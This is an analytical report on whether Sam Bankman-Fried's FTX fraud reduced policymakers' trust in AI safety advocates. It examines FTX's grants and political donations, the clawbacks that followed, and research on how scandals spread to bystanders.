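# The FTX collapse and the standing of AI safety advocates with policymakers

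## Who Bankman-Fried was, and what the claim of contagion says

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded and ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022. Such exchanges hold customers' money while they trade digital currencies. He is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Before FTX failed, he was the best-known donor in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. EA donors had funded much of the early work on AI safety, which aims to stop advanced AI from causing severe harm. After the failure, people who had never traded cryptocurrency found that the most famous person associated with their cause was accused of taking billions of dollars from his customers.

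Some of those people are AI safety advocates, which in this report means people or organisations that press governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI. The claim of contagion is that officials came to trust such advocates less because of what Bankman-Fried did.

Some advocates have no connection to EA, and "EA-linked" can mean at least three things: that EA donors fund the work, that people from the movement do it, or that the person openly belongs to the movement. An advocate often fits one of these descriptions but not another. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to start it, was once his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Whether Amodei counts as EA-linked depends on which kind of tie is meant, and officials who hear the label may not ask.

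### Effective altruism, and how AI became one of its causes

In an explainer, the French news agency AFP traces the movement's ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you also ought to make larger sacrifices for strangers in other countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty.

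If money given well saves lives, a person with a talent for making money can perhaps do more good on a trading floor than in an aid agency. People in the movement use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the pay. Bankman-Fried became its most famous example. By his own account, he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away.

AI came in later, by way of a worry about catastrophes. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. The reasoning runs roughly like this. People who will live in a thousand years count as much as people alive now, and there could be a huge number of them. An event that wiped out humanity would therefore cost far more than the lives of those it killed, and even a small cut in the chance of such an event would be worth a great deal. Someone who accepts all that, and who also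 thinks that advanced AI might escape human control, will put AI near the top of the list. (You can get to the same place without longtermism. If the danger is near enough, it threatens people who are already alive, and no philosophy about the far future is needed.)

Concern about AI also came from the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. AFP describes a heavy overlap in members and ideas between the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched a grant-making arm, the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on AI safety and other long-term risks but lasted less than a year.

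AI safety never became EA's only cause. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he says that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. This matters for the claim of contagion because the damage had to spread from one donor to a movement with several causes, and then to the particular people in it who lobby on AI.

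### The failure of FTX and the case against its founder

Officials knew Bankman-Fried long before they had reason to distrust him. FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. It advertised during the Super Bowl, and Bankman-Fried testified before Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). He was also one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns and causes, and FTX was worth $32 billion at its peak, according to Delouya's CNN report *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon* (2026).

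The fraud was fairly simple. FTX promised customers that their money was safe and would be used only for their trades on the exchange. Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also controlled, and spent it on risky investments, real estate and political donations, among other things. FTX could cover withdrawals as long as most customers left their money on the exchange. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw it, and FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. At sentencing, the judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

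On 2 November 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* lists them as two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Three of his four closest deputies had pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors, and they testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He is projected to be released in 2044.

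Bankman-Fried has kept fighting the verdict, mainly by arguing that FTX was short of cash but had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. The point about assets has some merit. Molly White, who has followed the case in her newsletter, notes that FTX's early investment in Anthropic became very valuable after the collapse and helped a good deal to repay customers. But on 12 June 2026 a panel of three federal appeals judges rejected his argument and upheld the conviction and the forfeiture. They held that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant anyone to lose money, because under a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, using a material lie to get someone's money is fraud even if the liar doesn't intend a loss. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges found that the fraud on customers was complete once the customers' money went to Alameda, however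 strongly he believed he might return it.

On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. He argues that the trial judge let the government suggest large losses while barring the defence from showing that customers got their money back, and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. His conviction stands unless the justices hear the case and rule for him. They were due to decide later in 2026 whether to hear it, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026).

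A pardon looks no more promising. In 2026 Bankman-Fried applied for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which according to Delouya would leave his conviction in place but restore rights such as voting once he had served his time. President Trump had already said in January that he would not pardon him. In July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against any clemency. Exame's *Senado dos EUA aprova por unanimidade resolução contra perdão a fundador* (2026) names Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, as its sponsor and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, as co-sponsor. The resolution is not binding, but it shows that Bankman-Fried still had a bad reputation in Congress nearly four years after the collapse.

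### Contagion, and three things that look like it

Reputational contagion happens when people who did no wrong are trusted less because others connect them with someone who did. For example, a customer might stop using an honest accountant after the accountant's business partner goes to prison.

Journalists tend to treat the damage to EA as settled. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) writes that Bankman-Fried was the movement's "standard bearer" until his conviction hurt its reputation. AFP's article on the movement's efforts to explain itself says EA was "badly damaged" by the collapse, though Robinson says in the article that things are now looking up. These one-line judgements about EA's general reputation may well be right, but they don't show whether officials thought less of people who lobby on AI.

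Even an advocate who clearly lost standing after November 2022 may have lost it for a reason other than contagion. People easily mistake three other reasons for contagion.

Contagion is different from blame that someone earned. Some people in the movement had done more than accept Bankman-Fried's money. MacAskill, for example, reportedly put him in touch with Elon Musk. An official who decides that someone who vouched for a fraudster is a poor judge of character has learned something about that person, and can learn the same about anyone who ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried. Contagion starts when the official also becomes less willing to trust a researcher who never met him. The distinction is less clear if the official thinks EA's ideas themselves encouraged the fraud, because a man who believes his money saves lives will find it easier to excuse how he gets it. That official has a reason,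 good or bad, to distrust everyone who holds those ideas, and would not accept that this is guilt by association.

Lost funding can also be mistaken for lost trust. The Future Fund stopped paying grants, and a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money that the company gave away before it failed (a clawback). An advocacy group that loses its main grant may dismiss its lobbyist and stop appearing at hearings. To outsiders, it then looks like one that policymakers no longer want to meet. A new donor would solve the funding problem but do little to restore lost trust.

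Another case is opportunistic attack, in which opponents use FTX against advocates they already disagreed with. When members of the Trump administration attacked EA by name in September 2026, they were answering calls for slower AI development that they rejected anyway. Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and it is hard to believe that he would have welcomed those calls if FTX were still in business. If an official would have held the same view had FTX never failed, the official's hostility is not evidence of contagion. But it may still cause contagion, because a listener with no opinion on AI who hears an attack that mentions Bankman-Fried could come away trusting the advocates less.

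### Four questions, and one imagined staffer

The collapse did lasting harm to advocates' standing with governments only if officials knew of the advocates' link to FTX, trusted advocates less because of it, acted differently as a result, and the effect lasted.

In a hypothetical case from the spring of 2023, a small group asks a senator's technology policy staffer for a meeting about a bill that would make AI companies test their largest models before release. The group got part of its 2022 budget from the FTX Future Fund.

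She may not know that. She has heard of Bankman-Fried, but as the crypto executive who gave money to many politicians. The group does not mention its grants when it introduces itself, and according to AFP, EA was little known outside the technology world and some academic and political circles until 2026. Even the Senate's vote against clemency shows only that senators knew about the man and the fraud. A senator could have opposed clemency without ever having heard that he paid for work on AI.

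If somebody tells her, she might not mind. The group took a legal grant from a donor who was widely admired at the time, and if her own senator's party took his money too, she can hardly be shocked that the group did. A colleague working for the other party might feel quite differently about the same grant. Or she may never have trusted the group, because she thinks talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction, in which case the FTX collapse can't reduce her trust in it.

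Now suppose that the news does bother her, and she trusts the group less. She may still act no differently, because her senator has already made up his mind about the bill, or because she hears the same case for testing from a computer scientist with no link to EA. Or she might take the group off her list of possible witnesses but keep working for the bill. That would harm the advocates without harming their cause, and anyone who looks only at whether the bill passes would miss it.

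Finally, she may act on her distrust for a while and then stop, because she changes jobs or because new AI models change her view of the risk, regardless of who is warning her about it. The effect could also fade and return, if an opponent writes a memo in 2026 reminding her successor where the group's money once came from. Someone who looked only at 2026 could not tell whether the effect had been revived or had lasted all along.

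Put as a probability, the share of officials with a lasting change in behaviour is

P(knew) × P(trusted less, if they knew) × P(acted differently, if they trusted less) × P(still do, if they acted differently).

If we assume, purely for illustration, that half of officials remain after each of the four steps, one in sixteen is left at the end. Steps that each sound quite likely can together leave few people. There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Some officials have more influence than others, and if the one in sixteen chairs the committee that handles the bill, the other fifteen hardly matter. People in government also rely on each other's judgment. A staffer who has never heard of the Future Fund may turn down a meeting because her boss told her to, and the boss may have had FTX in mind.

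The evidence comes from financial records, research on how scandals spread to bystanders, reporting and official statements, surveys and counts of advocates' activity, what governments later did, and how organisations tried to distance themselves. All of it is indirect, because no known survey has asked policymakers whether FTX changed their view of AI safety advocates. Most of it addresses only one or two of the four questions.

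## What the financial records show

The FTX Future Fund published its grants, so in the summer of 2022 a staffer could have looked up who was taking Bankman-Fried's money for work on AI. Election filings and documents from his prosecution cover most of the rest. These records clearly show a tie between Bankman-Fried and AI safety advocates, but it was weaker on AI policy than the best-known figures suggest.

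### Grants for AI safety

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, by its own count (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 went to AI, worth $20 million in total, which is 29% of the payments but only 15% of the money. The fund put more into preventing and surviving pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) and into effective altruism itself ($34 million).

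Most of the AI grants that the fund described paid for research or research training, work that rarely involves meeting senators. Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model, got $5 million. Cornell University got $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If the fund counted both grants under AI, they made up about a third of its AI total. Among the smaller grants, one researcher got $37,500, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety.

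One of the published examples was a $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on AI policy and high-skill immigration. Even if all of that money went to AI policy, it would be less than 1% of what the fund had committed. The true share could be higher because some grants went to intermediaries. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, got $15 million to give to others for work on nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues, and some of that may have reached people who work on AI policy.

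Outsiders, whom the fund called regrantors, recommended 60 of its 76 AI grants. The fund gave each of more than 100 regrantors a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. It usually approved their recommendations within three days, after checking for possible harms and conflicts of interest. Another 15 AI grants came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. The fund's own staff found the remaining recipient, which received roughly $4 million.

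A typical AI grantee had dealt with a regrantor or filled in an application form, and may never have spoken to Bankman-Fried. The grantees are therefore a good test of whether FTX's collapse led officials to distrust people who had done nothing to deserve it, such as a student with a $5,000 summer grant.

### The $530 million figure

A much larger figure came out after FTX failed. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which the education company DeepLearning.AI published in December 2022, reports a New York Times count that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That sounds as if Bankman-Fried had funded much of the field.

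But $500 million of the total was FTX's investment in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so, 6% of the total, matches the sum that DeepLearning.AI gives for the Future Fund's spending on AI safety. That averages a little over $400,000 for each of some 70 organisations. Some may never have received their full amount, since the count includes promises.

FTX spent the $500 million on Anthropic shares, which it could hope to sell at a profit. If Bankman-Fried worried about AI, he may also have liked owning part of a company that shared that worry. Fortune (2022) reported that he led Anthropic's $580 million funding round, so he was more than a passive shareholder in the company's early growth.

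Federal prosecutors treated the Anthropic purchase as another reckless investment. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), filed in March by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists Anthropic among Bankman-Fried's purchases with customers' money in late 2021 and early 2022, along with stakes in a crypto-mining company and an online bank, and a $30 million penthouse. Caroline Ellison, a former chief executive of Alameda, had told him in the autumn of 2021 that new venture investments were too risky, but he told her to go ahead. She had calculated that Alameda's debts exceeded its assets by $2.7 billion, excluding certain cryptocurrencies tied to FTX.

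FTX's investment in Anthropic proved very profitable, but too late to help Bankman-Fried. FTX held about 7.8% of the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate agreed to sell two-thirds of that stake for $884 million, or about $30 a share, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. At that price the whole stake would have been worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The largest of the 24 buyers, at $500 million, was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to CoinDesk (2024). Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had started his career, bought another $100 million.

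The estate could therefore recover the Anthropic money by selling its shares, without asking the company to return anything. This was not possible with the charities, which had no shares to sell.

According to the financial records, FTX's charitable giving to AI organisations was about $30 million. Officials' opinions may be influenced more by the misleading figure of over half a billion dollars, which includes share purchases. Someone who reads that FTX put that much into AI organisations is unlikely to look up how much of it was spent on shares.

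### Donations in other people's names

Politicians and political committees got far more of FTX's money than AI charities did. Prosecutors put the political donations at over $100 million. Bankman-Fried made them with two deputies, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, who acted as straw donors, giving somebody else's money in their own names.

The prosecutors were not consistent about how much of this was illegal. Their March 2024 memorandum first calls the whole $100 million unlawful and probably the largest campaign finance offence ever. Later they count over 300 unlawful contributions worth "tens of millions of dollars". The lower figure is safer to use for breaches of election law, because the prosecutors explain that those contributions were illegal either because a straw donor had lent his name or because a company had paid.

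American law limits how much one person may give a candidate and bars companies from giving to candidates at all. The scheme evaded both rules. Alameda sent money to bank accounts in the three men's names, and the money soon went on to the campaigns. The men recorded the transfers as loans or expenses, but most of the supposed loans had no written terms, no interest and no sign of repayment. Singh testified that Salame sent donations from Singh's account in Singh's name. In dozens of cases, using other people's names let Bankman-Fried give again to candidates he had already given to.

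Donating in other people's names also hid Bankman-Fried's politics. A second *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office in Salame's case in May, quotes a message in which Salame told a confidant that Republicans won't speak to a donor who gives to Democrats, and vice versa. Salame therefore became the public face of the Republican donations. Roll Call (2023) used campaign finance records to put his spending at no less than $23.7 million, nearly all of it for Republicans. Singh's name went on gifts to the left, including $1.1 million to the LGBTQ Victory Fund's federal committee in July 2022 (Fortune, 2023).

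Bankman-Fried never stood trial for breaking election law. The campaign finance charge was the last of eight counts in the original indictment. The Bahamas, which had extradited him, then told the American government that the extradition did not cover that count, and prosecutors had to drop it. In August 2023, a new indictment accused him of taking about $100 million from customers to pay for campaign contributions, as Gizmodo reported in *Prosecutors Say SBF Pushed FTX Execs to Make Extra Political Donations*. The judge let the jury hear about the donations as evidence of motive and of how the conspirators worked together.

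Bankman-Fried's seven guilty verdicts cover the theft of the money but not the breach of campaign finance law. At sentencing, his lawyers argued that the government had never proved the breach. But Salame and Singh had both pleaded guilty to conspiring to break campaign finance law, and prosecutors had traced the payments from account to account, so the basic facts are hardly in doubt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Salame received a 90-month prison sentence for this and for helping to run an unlicensed money-transfer business.

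### What the political money was for

Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried wanted to improve his standing in Washington, raise FTX's profile, and win over candidates who could help pass laws that suited FTX or his "personal agenda". The only legislative subject they specify is the regulation of FTX and its industry. Salame wrote more bluntly that the money would "weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems" and do the same among Republicans.

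The prosecutors do not mention AI in their account of the donations. It could be part of the "personal agenda", or of the "other causes" they mention in the Salame memorandum, and lawyers trying to show greed had little reason to dwell on AI even if they came across it. They did write that Bankman-Fried and other employees "purported to follow" effective altruism, whereas Salame simply wanted money and influence. So some officials certainly knew about the tie between FTX and the movement, but prosecutors who had read the company's private messages are not typical officials.

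The largest known recipient was Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose declared focus was pandemics. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*, a donor table compiled from election filings, shows that Bankman-Fried gave the group $9 million on 4 February 2022 and $4 million on 15 March. By the end of June he had given $23 million of the $28 million it had raised.

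His brother Gabe ran a separate lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* explains that campaign finance law forced the brothers into a roundabout arrangement. Gabe's group vetted candidates from both parties and endorsed those it expected to champion pandemic prevention. The super PAC considered these endorsements when deciding where to spend.

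Guarding Against Pandemics also lobbied Congress directly. InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that the group hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying in 2022. The group backed a $30 billion package for pandemic preparedness and advertised in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes the package needed. Congressional offices that met with people funded by Bankman-Fried were much more likely to hear about pandemics than about AI.

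About half of what Protect Our Future had spent by late July 2022 went on Carrick Flynn, a Democrat from the EA movement running for an open House seat in Oregon. Flynn called pandemic prevention his first priority. Willamette Week (2022), a Portland newspaper, searched the election records shortly before the primary and found that the committee had put $10,277,511 into the race. The committee also spent nearly $940,000 against Andrea Salinas, one of Flynn's opponents and the only Democrat it spent money against.

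Voters could not easily trace all the support for Carrick Flynn, a Democratic candidate who lost his race. One committee supporting him, Justice Unites Us, said it aimed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. Its only donation had come from Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

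Something similar happened in Vermont, where the straw-donor scheme is hard to separate from the pandemic cause. Puck reported that Gabe's group at first liked Lieutenant Governor Gray, a House candidate, because she cared about pandemic preparedness, but lost interest in her after a disappointing video call. A super PAC that had seemed to have no money then spent more than $1 million to help her rival, Becca Balint. Puck traced the plan to political aides of Bankman-Fried and Singh. Judging by the amount, this seems to have been the $1.1 million that Singh had given to the LGBTQ Victory Fund's committee.

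Some people doubted that the brothers cared about pandemics at all. NBC News noted that several of the politicians the groups backed, including Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, also supported the crypto industry. After the collapse, The New Republic's *Who Is Sean McElwee, the Progressive Buddy of Sam Bankman-Fried?* quoted a harsher critic, the progressive strategist Max Berger. Berger, a former ally of McElwee, a pollster who advised Bankman-Fried, said the aim was "to shield crypto from government oversight".

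Both motives could be real. Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied for pandemic spending that had no obvious benefit for a crypto exchange, and a politician who liked crypto could also want better vaccines. But the suspicion matters even if it was unfair, because an official who concluded that a good cause had served as cover for a business might be warier the next time a technology company asked for safety rules. Distrust could reach AI advocates this way even though none of the money was about AI. Payment records can't show whether anyone reasoned like this.

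The larger payments can be sorted by the purpose that the donor or the recipient declared:

| Declared purpose | Payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention | Bankman-Fried to Protect Our Future, up to June 2022 | $23 million |
| Republican candidates and causes | Salame, in his own name | at least $23.7 million |
| Democratic campaigns for Congress | Bankman-Fried to House Majority PAC and Senate Majority PAC | $6.5 million |
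| Cryptocurrency | Bankman-Fried to GMI PAC, an industry committee | $2 million |
| AI policy | None | $0 |

The accuracy of the labels depends on the honesty of the people who chose them. Judging by Salame's own messages, much of the money given to Republicans should be classified under cryptocurrency.

The table accounts for about $55 million, roughly half of what the prosecutors counted. The other half could include a donation for AI policy, but this looks unlikely because the other large recipients on record include Future Forward and Emily's List, which help elect Democrats. Bankman-Fried may also have hoped that a congressman who owed him a favour on pandemics would later listen to him about AI, but the payment records contain no evidence of this.

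On this evidence, FTX's AI money and its political money mostly went to different people. The AI grants funded research by people who seldom lobbied, while the political money went to parties and to candidates whose positions on pandemics or crypto Bankman-Fried's side liked. An AI safety advocate who visited Congress in 2023 might have been funded in part by an FTX grant, but was very unlikely to have been part of Bankman-Fried's political operation.

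### The money that came back

The bankruptcy estate tried to recover the money for FTX's creditors. The federal government sought the political donations, arguing that they were illegal and that Bankman-Fried had paid for them with the proceeds of fraud.

The danger for AI groups was that FTX's bankruptcy estate could try to claw back their grants. Gifts are easier to recover than payments for purchases, because the bankrupt company got nothing of value in return. In late 2022, people at several AI organisations anonymously told reporters that they feared for their grants. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported that the estate was looking into a gift to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, while Bankman-Fried was on trial a year later. He had given the center $6.5 million in 2022. If the $30 million for AI charity includes that gift, the center got more than a fifth of the total.

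An inquiry like that can do damage in two ways. The group may have to set money aside in case it loses, which is a loss of funding. It also puts the group's name next to FTX's in the news about a year after the collapse, when an official who had missed the connection the first time might notice it. (Opponents have since used lists of grants to map who funds whom in AI policy.)

Many organisations with no connection to AI were in the same position. In February 2022 the Bankman-Fried family's foundation announced a $5 million grant to the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. The newsroom ended the relationship after the fraud allegations and said it would find other money for the work.

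Politicians were the largest group of recipients. Soon after the collapse, three of the Democratic Party's main campaign arms said they would return more than $1 million, The Verge reported. From March 2023 the government, with help from the US Marshals and the FBI, wrote to candidates and committees to ask for the rest. A year later, 251 of them had returned $3,348,957.23 to the government, and eight recipients had returned another $281,356 to the estate. Together, that is less than 4% of $100 million. The average return to the government was about $13,000, so most of those who returned money had received little.

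The big committees took longer. Benzinga's *Former FTX Executives Asked To Return $13 Million In Political Donations* reports that in late 2024 the government was still negotiating with Senate Majority PAC, Future Forward and others over about $13.25 million in donations. Protect Our Future still exists but is barely active. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac* shows that in a filing for the 2026 election cycle it had $350,114 in the bank, no income and $82 of spending.

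In February 2025 the court issued its final forfeiture order, which lists more than 250 political donations that recipients had given back. At one point, one in three members of Congress had taken money from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives, according to CoinDesk's *Private Jets, Political Cash Among $1B in Sam Bankman-Fried's Forfeited Assets* (2025).

Campaign treasurers learned from the government's letters that their campaigns had taken stolen money. Each letter concerned the campaign's own donation and gave the treasurer no reason to think about AI. Many members of Congress had a financial tie to Bankman-Fried at least as direct as that of the AI researchers he funded. Like the imagined staffer, they may have found it hard to blame other recipients, but they may also have been keener to avoid anyone who would remind people of the tie. The ledgers are consistent with either reaction,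 and equally consistent with a member returning $5,000 and not thinking about it again.

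## Research on how scandals spread to people who were not involved

Studies of how audiences treated bystanders after other scandals give a rough idea of how much harm to expect, and who would suffer it. They help because payment records can't show how officials reacted to the people around Bankman-Fried. None of the studies concerns AI, and most are about shoppers or donors rather than officials.

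### Actors who had worked with the wrong writer

The closest parallel is the Hollywood blacklist. In the early 1950s the American film industry refused to employ about 300 actors, writers and others whom it suspected of being communists. Hundreds more lost work because they had once worked with someone on the blacklist. In *Stained Red*, Pontikes, Negro and Rao (2010) tracked who found work in feature films between 1945 and 1960. They looked at artists whose co-workers were blacklisted only after the two had worked together. Those artists were in much the same position as a researcher who took a Future Fund grant in spring 2022, when the donor was still widely admired.

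A single blacklisted co-worker reduced an artist's chance of finding work by 13%, according to Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010), a summary from Rao's business school. For actors who had worked with a writer who was later blacklisted, the reduction was 20%. Success didn't reliably protect artists. Those who had appeared in a top-ten film were 16% less likely to find a job, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films and 9% for Oscar winners. Perhaps a hit film made the tie easier to notice, and an Oscar gave employers a separate reason to hire. If so, the most exposed AI safety advocates would be those who are prominent because of the movement itself, while a computer scientist with a major prize would have some protection.

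A 13% fall in the chance of finding work is harmful, but much less severe than being blacklisted. Most of the artists who would otherwise have found work still found it. If officials treated AI safety advocates the same way, an advocate who would have got 100 meetings would get 87, and might never notice the difference.

The Hollywood blacklist also suggests that a scandal can harm a group even if officials still trust it, which bypasses one of the four questions. A studio head could turn away an actor he didn't believe was a communist because he feared that Congress or the public would object. Similarly, a Senate staffer could trust a group and still leave it off her witness list because she doesn't want to explain its old grants to a reporter. The chain of probabilities in the first section counts only harm caused by lost trust, so it leaves out officials who are merely cautious.

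Hollywood studios faced much stronger pressure than Congressional offices did over FTX. A Congressional committee was searching for communists in the film industry, whereas nobody was looking for offices that had met an AI researcher with an FTX grant, and a third of Congress had itself taken FTX money. The Hollywood figures are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the spillover from FTX than to a prediction of it.

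### What makes a scandal spread

*The infection of bad company* (2012) proposes a model in which stigma spreads to a person's companions through both spontaneous reactions and deliberate thought. A staffer might feel uneasy as soon as she hears "FTX" and "AI safety" in one sentence, or she might reason that people who took the money must have been careless. An advocate can answer that reasoning with facts about how the grants worked, but the facts may do less to ease the staffer's initial unease.

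In marketing research, Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, used three experiments to identify when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of competing brands or of the product in general. According to Arway (2019), in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, a master's thesis that builds on their work, a scandal spreads to another brand only if it brings that brand to mind and people think it is evidence about that brand. For example, if McDonald's sells contaminated beef, a customer may think of other burger chains and assume that they buy their meat in the same way, but she is unlikely to think of her bank.

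Bankman-Fried was a crypto executive, a Democratic donor and an effective altruist, and his crime was taking customers' deposits from an exchange. For most people, that crime raises suspicion mainly about other crypto exchanges. They would suspect effective altruism only if they knew he belonged to the movement and thought the connection mattered. To suspect AI safety advocates, they would also have to extend their suspicion from the movement to one of its causes. AI safety advocates were therefore unlikely to be the main victims unless somebody pointed out the connection to an official.

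Scandals spread more easily between organisations that share a name. In research on car recalls, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017), Borah and Tellis found that concern about one car spreads most readily to others with the same name or from the same country. A 1% rise in concerns about a rival car cost a brand about $3.8 million a month in sales. The name "effective altruism" can spread concern in the same way. Groups that describe themselves as part of the movement share that name with Bankman-Fried, and a reporter or an opponent can also apply it to a group that only took a grant and doesn't use the name itself.

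It is less clear whether a scandal spreads further when the wrongdoer is famous. The recall study found more spread when dominant brands were involved, perhaps because people take the best-known member of a group as typical. But a restaurant experiment suggests the opposite. Participants read about invented disease outbreaks at real American chains and said whether they would still visit others. According to WSU Everett's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants*, an outbreak at a leading chain such as McDonald's put people off its direct competitor Wendy's but had little effect on lesser-known chains. An outbreak at a lesser-known chain put people off both leading and lesser-known chains, and even off Outback Steakhouse, which isn't a fast-food restaurant. Perhaps people blame a famous company's failure on the company and an obscure company's failure on the whole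 industry. If officials think like this, Bankman-Fried's fame may have helped the advocates by making the fraud seem like his alone.

The FTX collapse probably raised the most suspicion of AI safety advocates among officials who knew little about the field. Ahluwalia and her co-authors found that when people don't know a brand, bad news about one of its qualities also lowers their opinion of related qualities that the news never mentioned. Good news doesn't spread this way, and among people committed to the brand, bad news hardly spreads at all. This research is about different qualities of a single brand, so applying it to different organisations is a stretch. In late 2022 few officials had met anyone who worked on AI safety. A staffer who first learned of the field by hearing that a fraudster had funded it would have had no other knowledge of it to weigh against that, unlike one who had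 spent two years working with one of its researchers.

### Evidence from charities

Advocacy groups are more like charities than carmakers, so a charity scandal is a closer comparison. In February 2018, news broke of sexual misconduct by staff of the aid agency Oxfam. Sight Magazine reports that in a survey of 1,000 people in Britain that spring by the consultancy nfpSynergy, 54% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities, down from 60% the previous November. The researchers had expected a steeper fall. They found that the scandal mainly damaged trust in aid and development agencies, which the public already trusted less, and that other kinds of charity were not affected.

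In Australia the scandal had even less effect. The development policy blog Devpolicy compared trust in aid organisations before and after the scandal and found a difference of a fifth of a point on an 11-point scale, which could easily be chance. Earlier research suggested that trust had, if anything, been falling, so the scandal probably didn't interrupt a rise.

Donors sound harsher when asked directly about misconduct. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen* reports that Give.org, which evaluates charities, surveyed donors about sexual harassment, and that one of its researchers concluded that an incident affects the charity, its cause and then the wider sector. Some of the gap may arise because it is easy to tell a pollster that you would punish a whole sector, whereas the Oxfam surveys measured trust after a real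 scandal and didn't ask people to predict their reaction.

The British result implies that the harm to AI safety advocates depends on how officials classify the field. If officials see it as a branch of effective altruism, its advocates are like the other aid agencies and should expect some harm. If they see it as a subject in computer science, its advocates are more like the hospices and animal shelters, which the Oxfam scandal did not harm. Officials could take either view in 2023, and an advocate could influence which one they took.

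### How long the damage lasts, and who gains from it

Customers withdrew money from the funds of Skandia, a Swedish financial company, after a scandal at the firm. In *The Skandia Scandal*, Greve reports that every further mention of the scandal led to more withdrawals, and that the company took three years to recover. *Undeserved Loss*, a 2009 paper by Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, examines how the loss of confidence spread to innocent firms. Such firms presumably recover sooner than the one at the centre of the scandal.

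For someone who only took an FTX grant, the three years from the Skandia case is therefore a generous estimate of how long the damage would last, and that period would have ended in November 2025. But the damage may last longer, because each new mention seems to add to it, and the trial, the sentence and the appeals kept bringing FTX back into the news.

A scandal can also help competitors. Arway recalls that when New York taxi drivers went on strike over President Trump's travel ban in 2017, many people thought Uber was undermining the strike and deleted its app. They moved to Lyft, which publicly promised $1 million to a civil liberties group. Officials have a limited number of meetings and witness seats, so if EA-linked advocates lost some of them, someone else probably got them. That could be a critic who thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms such as biased software.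 If it was instead a professor with no tie to the movement who gives the same warning about catastrophe, the cause would lose nothing.

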